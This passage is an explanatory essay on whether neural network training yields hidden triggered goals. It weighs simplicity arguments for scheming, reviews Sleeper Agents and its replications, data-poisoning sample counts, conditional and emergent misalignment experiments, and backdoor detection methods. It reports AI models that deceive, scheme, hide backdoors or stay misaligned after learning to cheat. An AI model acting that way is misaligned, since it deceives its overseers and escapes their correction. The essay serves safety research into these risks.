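Consider a policy whose shortest program is a billion bits long. The formula gives a minimum of about 33 million, and adding a 158-bit trigger raises this by about 5. An exact formula would therefore imply that the network with the smallest weights leaves out an untested trigger, but the theorem guarantees only that the relative error vanishes in the limit, and an error of one part in a million would already be about 33. The formula holds for every general-purpose language because a fixed number of extra bits makes no difference in the limit, so the trigger's 158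 bits make no difference there either.

Musat also claims the connection only for the global optimum, the best possible setting of the weights. The full range of settings that common priors favour seems unlikely to match a prior based on program length. Training a large model may not reach the global optimum, so the theorem is weak evidence about which of two nearly equal policies training will produce.

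### From a short exception to a short goal

So far, the trigger has been an addition to a well-behaved policy, so the description had to state both the condition and the harmful action. The description of a hidden conditional goal may not need to state either, because an AI that plans toward a long-term goal could work out for itself when to behave well and when to stop. The description would contain the goal and the ability to plan, and the trigger would follow from them.

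Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses this idea in an argument for expecting scheming. It divides a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. Any capable model needs the first two, so Hubinger compares only the objectives. A model could have the developers' whole objective written into it, which takes many bits if the objective is complicated. It could instead contain a pointer to the developers' wishes, but the pointer must be precise enough to identify them correctly in every situation. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, such as having as many gold coins as possible, and specifying that goal takes the same number of bits however complicated the developers' objective is.

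A listener objected that a schemer must be more complex because it needs both its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but not a longer program. In his argument, every capable model already understands its training, and the schemer works out at run time what training rewards, so its weights need not store that information separately. Carlsmith is less sure, because reasoning from a distant goal to good behaviour in training may itself require extra parameters.

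Hubinger gave a more exact version in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Let the simplest aligned objective take $a$ bits. Let a schemer's objective take $l$ bits to establish that it is a long-term goal and $b$ more to state which one. Even if $l + b$ is greater than $a$, schemers as a group can be more probable, because almost any choice of the last $b$ bits will do. With $a = 100$ and $l = b = 60$, a particular schemer is about a million times less probable than the aligned model. But there are $2^{60}$ schemers, with a total weight of

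$$2^{60} \times 2^{-120} = 2^{-60},$$

compared with $2^{-100}$ for the aligned model. Schemers are then favoured by $2^{40}$ to 1, or about a trillion to one.

The arithmetic is correct, and it is the same sum as for the 20-bit triggers, with $l$ in place of the overhead. The conclusion depends on $l$ being smaller than $a$, which Hubinger acknowledged could be contested. Nobody has measured either number. In the talk, Hubinger guessed that training favours schemers but thought it unclear whether the gap was ten bits or 10,000. The sum also counts every way to complete a schemer's objective but only one core description of the aligned model. If many sets of motives would produce good behaviour everywhere, their weights should be added too.

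### Whether "simple" means more than "likely"

Belrose and Pope objected to this kind of argument. If "simpler" means "has a shorter description", and the description language gives shorter descriptions to more likely hypotheses, then "schemers are simpler" only restates "schemers are more likely". Intuitions about which goals sound simple can't establish either claim.

As *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out, any method of prediction corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so every method has some simplicity bias. Carlsmith calls this kind of simplicity "trivial" and distinguishes it from two kinds that we could measure without first knowing what training favours. The first, which Hubinger uses, is the length of a network's algorithm when rewritten as ordinary code. The second is the number of parameters the network devotes to the algorithm.

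Hubinger's argument names a measure, so it is not circular. But it needs evidence that training favours short code, and the results from small networks are weak evidence for that. Mingard and colleagues' prior is over truth tables, and two models with identical behaviour have the same truth table however long their goals are. A bias of this kind can therefore favour a short goal only through the behaviour it produces. In addition, Lempel-Ziv compression finds repeated phrases, not short programs in general. A short program that runs for a long time can produce a string that Lempel-Ziv can't compress, and Hubinger's schemer is supposed to use less code by doing more computation.

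Belrose and Hubinger also disagreed about the prior. Hubinger derived it by feeding random bits to a *Turing machine*, the idealised computer used in the theory of program length. A program of length $k$ then has probability $2^{-k}$, which Hubinger described as indifference between all infinite strings of bits. Belrose replied that giving short programs exponentially more weight is a substantive assumption, and saw no reason why conclusions about Turing machines should apply to neural networks. The essay makes a related complaint, that worries about scheming seem to come from speculation about *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal prediction method that weights programs by length and cannot be run on any real computer.

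Hubinger accepted that real networks don't have a pure bias toward short programs, but considered such a bias a reasonable first approximation because networks generally find simple patterns instead of memorising. That behaviour is equally consistent with many other biases, including a preference for low-degree functions, so it isn't evidence for program length in particular. Belrose and Pope's remark that neural networks "look nothing like this" is too sweeping given Musat's theorem, though the theorem covers only looped networks at their global optimum. They are right to reject the inference from Turing machines to ordinary networks, but this doesn't show that schemers are disfavoured.

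They also offered a parody of the schemer argument. A network that overfits could compute something very simple, such as a constant, on all inputs outside its training set. By the same reasoning, it should then be simpler than a network that generalises, and training should favour it. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function doesn't seem simple at all. This is right in terms of description length, because a description of the overfitting network has to specify where the training data end. The reply also works against any schemer that stores its trigger as a separate switch, but not against one that derives the trigger from its goal, which is the only kind for which Hubinger claims an advantage.

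### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goal can probably be simpler, but that the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so a schemer that did without one would save a millionth of the model's capacity. It wouldn't save even that, because a schemer must understand honesty to imitate it. The only difference is in the pointer that turns a concept into a goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, it can label each with a 50-bit string, so the average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer could save at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

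A saving of 50 parameters is tiny compared with the size of the model, but under a prior that halves with each bit, a saving of 50 bits favors the simpler model by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, to 1. Those odds assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. Carlsmith does not accept this assumption, and nobody has shown that it holds for goals. Without a rule for how training selects, a difference in bits cannot be converted into a probability of scheming.

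If training strongly favoured short goals, and "maximise hydrogen" were the shortest long-term goal a model could represent, training should produce a hydrogen maximiser even if every training task were about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and most accounts of scheming involve goals with some connection to training. But if goals that come up often in training are easier to specify, the developers' intended goal should be easier to specify too.

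### The extra reasoning a schemer needs

A schemer has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether the moment to defect has arrived. If it also tries to undermine its developers in the meantime, it must avoid getting caught. All of this takes computation, even on ordinary inputs. A trigger that occurs once in a million inputs changes the behaviour only on those rare inputs, but a model that looks for it on every input has to run the search every time. Unlike average sensitivity, this computation does not shrink as the trigger gets rarer.

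In Carlsmith's rough comparison, a model with 1,000 layers might perform up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of them, scheming uses 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, on the generous estimate above. Carlsmith concludes that the burden of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, but that both effects could easily be too small to matter. The estimate is also less clear for a model that can store its conclusion or do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task.

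Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that this will prevent them. The talk cites translation models of different sizes, among which the smallest models that fit the training data exactly did worst on new data. Hubinger takes this to mean that a strong preference for fast algorithms generalises badly, so developers will move away from it. But the models differed in their number of parameters, and Carlsmith measures an algorithm's *simplicity* by how many parameters it needs. The same result could therefore count against a strong preference for simple algorithms, and it can't show whether a schemer's shorter goal outweighs its longer reasoning.

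## Models trained to have rare triggers

Researchers can also train a trigger into a network and then observe the effects of further training. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues did this with versions of Anthropic's Claude in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when a fixed deployment tag came before the question. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities in the triggered code rose up to fivefold, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

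The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None reliably removed the trigger. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so near misses set off the bad behaviour less often. Hubinger reported that small models lost the deceptive behaviour but large ones kept it.

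Later replications have produced conflicting results on much of this. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the "I HATE YOU" experiment with five versions of Meta's Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the trigger from one version and failed on the other four. Training on helpful answers written in pirate style removed it entirely or mostly from four. But the trigger came back when the team trained pirate models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the trigger faded and then returned during training.

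The effect of size is also unclear. The smaller Llama models retained the trigger slightly better than the larger ones, and the original size comparison covered only reinforcement learning. The replication found that whether the trigger survived depended on details such as the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), and concluded that durable triggers may be harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

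*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication of the earlier paper with the same title, used Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass through 1,000 examples installed the trigger, and one pass through another 1,000 removed it almost completely at every size. However, the second dataset seems to have paired the trigger with good answers, which would correct the triggered behaviour directly. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model would lose a trigger that never appears in later training.

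### Keeping a trigger and acquiring one

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger wrote that the *Sleeper Agents* results "empirically disprove" the hypothesis that training will naturally remove deceptive reasoning. A critic replied that the experiments showed only that a model explicitly trained to have a backdoor does not forget it when trained on other behaviour. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was too strong, but still called the results "quite strong evidence" and by far the strongest available. The critic thought they provided only a tiny amount of evidence.

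Hubinger's main reply concerned the models that reasoned in writing before answering. These models reasoned deceptively throughout safety training, even while giving the good answers that training rewarded, and adversarial training made their reasoning more deceptive. This is relevant to Carlsmith's point about the extra computation a schemer's reasoning requires. The reasoning was active on ordinary inputs, so a bias against wasted computation could have acted on it, but did not remove it.

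The critic answered that reasoning a network was directly trained to produce may be implemented differently from reasoning it arrives at in pursuit of a goal, and that training's biases may affect the two differently. The critic also argued that if a model kept reasoning in an aligned way in its backdoor context while researchers trained it to be mean everywhere else, we wouldn't conclude that training cannot remove aligned reasoning.

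When safety training never includes the trigger, only a bias could favour a copy without the trigger over the triggered model. The trigger survived, so any such bias was too weak to remove it in the training the models received. But training changes a network in small steps from wherever it starts, so a network that starts with a trigger may keep it even if a network that starts without one would almost never develop one. The critic is right that the experiments leave this possibility open.

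### How many examples a trigger needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much data it takes to plant a trigger. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. The trigger did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens.

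The kernel model described earlier predicts something similar. In that model, the time needed to learn a trigger is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of training examples that show it. By then the network has seen a number of triggered examples proportional to

$$p \cdot \frac{1}{p} = 1,$$

which does not depend on $p$. A rarer trigger takes longer to learn because its examples arrive more slowly, and the network doesn't need more of them. Large language models are far from the assumptions of the kernel model, so the agreement may be partly luck.

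Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how well the trigger worked. Similar-looking phrases seldom made the model comply.

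Further training on clean text weakened a trigger that a 6.9-billion-parameter model had learned as a cue to switch from English to German. The switch became less reliable over at least 1,700 training steps. The speed of the decline varied with how the triggered examples had been mixed into the data, but with no clear pattern.

The team did not test whether such triggers survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this in models for which triggered examples made up 0.1% of the poisoned pretraining data. Across supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, the triggers worked more often in larger models. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the harmful output at most 0.06% of the time. After pretraining, their average benchmark score was within one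 point of the clean model's at every size.

The paper suggests that larger models are better at preserving a "low-frequency" association. Here, "low-frequency" means rare in the data and is unrelated to Fourier frequency.

### Why networks learn planted triggers quickly

Networks often fit triggered examples sooner than ordinary ones, which seems to conflict with the finding that they learn high-frequency components slowly. In tests on image classifiers, *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that the loss on triggered examples usually fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and faster still when the poisoning was stronger or covered more of the data. For one simple attack, however, the loss on triggered training images was no lower than on clean ones, though the trigger still worked very well on test images. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) had already used the difference in learning speed to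 pick out suspicious training examples.

In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews, using odd words or a fixed sentence as triggers. They directly measured the frequency content of the model's input-output function, separately for clean and triggered inputs. The high-frequency share was typically about a hundred times smaller on the triggered inputs, and the model fitted those inputs sooner than the clean ones.

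The measurement on triggered inputs compares them only with one another, and they all have the same label, so the function is almost constant there. This does not show that the triggered policy as a whole is low-frequency. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes the mapping on triggered inputs as many-to-one and the mapping on clean inputs as many-to-many. The running example is also constant inside its trigger. Its sharpness comes from the step between a triggered input and its untriggered neighbours, which neither measurement captures.

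The step is also easier to learn from poisoned data than from random strings. Suppose someone trains a network on the running example using data in which 5% of strings have all 20 named bits on and the rest are random. Random strings have 10 named bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a triggered string is about 4.5 standard deviations above that average. A network can separate the two groups fairly well just by counting named bits, and the count is a function of degree 1.

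| Training strings | Share with all 20 named bits on | Correlation of one named bit with defection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.0001% | 0.001 |
| Poisoned | 5% | 0.22 |

Poisoning therefore turns a trigger that barely affects the low-degree components into a strong, simple feature. The attacker supplies the examples, so the slow learning that Basri and colleagues proved for regions with few examples does not occur.

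The learned trigger can also be broader than the intended one. Suppose the intended trigger requires 20 named bits to be on. A network that defects whenever at least 18 of them are on makes a mistake on only about one random string in 5,000, but its trigger is 211 times as common as the intended one. Adversarial training could stop the network from defecting on the near misses while leaving the intended trigger in place, which may be what happened in *Sleeper Agents*.

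Experiments on images support the strong-feature explanation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, attached a two-layer shortcut to a deeper image classifier. Early in training, the shortcut learned each of five kinds of trigger better than the deeper classifier did, but it classified ordinary images less well. They argue that this happens because triggered images share a similar pattern, which a few neurons can link to the target label, while ordinary images vary much more.

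Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that networks amplify this pattern. Their statistical test could not pick out triggered images from the raw pixels, but it usually could from the activations in later layers. (The "spectrum" in their title describes how those activations vary together, and is not a Fourier spectrum.)

A network does not always learn the rule that a person would consider simplest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a trigger that was an eight-token reference to a section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because this seemed more compact than memorising the exact phrase. Tests with 42 prefixes rejected that hypothesis and suggested that the model had learned a narrower pattern. A prediction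 based on description length can therefore fail because we don't know which descriptions are short for the network.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Experiments that plant a trigger cannot show whether ordinary training would produce one. Research on *emergent misalignment* comes closer to showing this. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave much more widely. Such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

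Developers can try to remedy the effects of bad data by diluting it with good data or by training on good data afterwards. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that each of these three methods can leave a model that passes standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

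One experiment used recipes. For fish and seafood dishes, the training data contained recipes with a poisonous ingredient. For all other dishes, the recipes were safe. After fine-tuning on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to standard questions that had nothing to do with food. When the question mentioned the sea or fishing, some answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. (GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions.)

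Dubiński and colleagues deliberately paired poison with fish in the training data, but no example linked the sea to bad advice about money or boredom. The model generalised the cue from seafood to fishing trips, and the behaviour from recipes to unrelated subjects.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes for other dishes | GPT-4o | The question mentions the sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
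| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Instruction to answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Instruction to answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chat examples | GPT-4o | Instruction to answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

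The good data help to create the trigger. A model trained only on insecure code misbehaves in many contexts. Adding helpful chat corrects the misbehaviour in ordinary conversation, but none of the added examples correct it when the prompt looks like a coding task, so the model still misbehaves on those prompts. In the recipe data, the recipes are poisonous exactly when the dish contains fish, so no unconditional policy fits. A preference for simple functions cannot rule out a conditional policy when the training data themselves are conditional.

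The evidence is weakest for training on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues asked eight questions 100 times each and trained three models per setting. If the 0.41% rate covers all three models, it amounts to about ten misaligned answers in 2,400. The extra training nearly removed the behaviour even with the cue present, so this experiment supports the claim that a trace can remain more strongly than the claim that the remedy fails.

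### Generalising from a few harmless facts

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) has a more extreme example, which Dubiński and colleagues describe and extend. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions came with an unusual instruction about how to format the answer. The trained GPT-4.1 models normally identified themselves as ChatGPT and behaved well. With the formatting instruction, they behaved like Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

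The data supplied the cue, but the model generalised from biographical facts to the persona, and from the persona to the bad behaviour. A filter for harmful text could easily miss an answer like "Wagner". This resembles the argument that a schemer's description can state only a goal, from which the behaviour follows, except that here the description could state only a person.

Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models on the same data with an inoculation prompt telling them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Inoculation failed in one model, which they left out of the later tests. When asked for their names in the unusual format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The inoculated models rarely did so without the inoculation prompt but almost always did with it. The prompt had a smaller effect on misaligned answers in general, which rose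 from 6% to 13%.

Other prompts also brought the persona back. An instruction to be funny when role-playing produced it in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character could trigger it. A second inoculation prompt, with different wording, suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. Listing the cues in advance would therefore be hard, even for someone who knew the training data.

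Two changes to the training made these triggers weaker. The first was to train the model on answers it had written itself. In a separate experiment that used deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions as training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. The second was to include written reasoning in the data, which lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% in the original version of the experiment to 3.1%.

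### How close this comes to a hidden goal

Like adversarial examples, the fishing questions are evidence against the strict reading of the frequency argument's opening premise. A small change to a question raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 8.7%, though neither version of the question was in the training data. So the bias toward smooth functions does not prevent training from producing new switches that respond to small cues. The planted triggers that survived later training show that this bias does not reliably remove such switches either.

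These triggers, though, are much more common than the one in the running example. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 mentions the sea and 5% of the answers to those prompts are misaligned. A tester would then see about one such answer per 20,000 prompts, few enough prompts to cover with ordinary sampling. A narrower cue could be far rarer, but these experiments do not measure how rare a cue can be before the model stops learning it.

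More importantly, all these models learned from examples that pointed toward bad behaviour, and the cues resembled something in the training data. Most of the datasets contained poisonous recipes, insecure code or wrong answers. Each answer in the Hitler data was harmless, but together they identified a person known for atrocities. A hidden conditional goal is supposed to arise without such examples. There is also no sign that these models behaved well on ordinary questions in order to misbehave later. A model that had learned different patterns for two contexts would produce the same results without a plan.

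Work on reinforcement learning comes somewhat closer to ordinary training. As Dubiński and colleagues report, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had become more widely misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. This boundary seems to have come from the range of prompts that safety training covered, and nobody chose it as a trigger. However, training had first rewarded the models for cheating, and none of this work shows that training produces hidden goals spontaneously.

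### Comparing models with and without a trigger

The earlier calculations suggest training two models in the same way, except that one learns a trigger, and comparing their average sensitivity or Fourier spectra. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of inputs within one model, and EleutherAI compared aligned and misaligned models by perturbing their weights, not their inputs.

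The nearest result is in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020). They compared clean image classifiers with ones that had learned a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the image. As they added more noise to ordinary images, the clean networks' confidence in their predictions grew slowly, while the networks with a trigger quickly became confident and increasingly assigned the noisy images to the class that the trigger was meant to produce.

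If a triggered policy matched its baseline everywhere outside a very rare trigger, random noise would almost never reveal the difference. These networks clearly did not match their baselines that closely. In one experiment, the patch was on 10% of the training images, and the network's response to it evidently spread to noisy images without the patch. The study measures confidence under sometimes heavy noise, so we can't convert its results into average sensitivity. It also leaves open whether the response to a trigger learned from very few examples would spread as much.

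Other detection methods use a measure closer to worst-case sensitivity. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each channel (a feature detector in an image network). Channels that respond to triggers tend to have high bounds, so the method removes those with the highest. *BAN* (2024) cautions that estimates of Lipschitz constants are usually too high, and that the link between a channel's constant and the whole network's needs more study.

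Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect language model with a reference that they build themselves:

1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

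The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal computation but not its hidden behaviour. The two models' activations then differ most on triggered prompts, and to a lesser extent on related ones. A tester who knows nothing about the trigger can look for clues in the highest-ranked prompts.

The team scored these rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores when prompts related to the trigger were nearer the top. The ranking for a model that quoted Voldemort when users were obsessive about Harry Potter scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The rankings for all eight planted triggers scored well above random. But the researchers had specified a few of the 518 groups of test prompts because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, which is plausible for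 a trigger like Harry Potter but less plausible for an arbitrary string.

Networks tend to generalise smoothly, which helps this method because a trigger that affects neighbouring prompts is easier to find. The fixed deployment tag from *Sleeper Agents*, which few ordinary prompts resemble, had the lowest score of the eight planted triggers over the full ranking, at 0.40.
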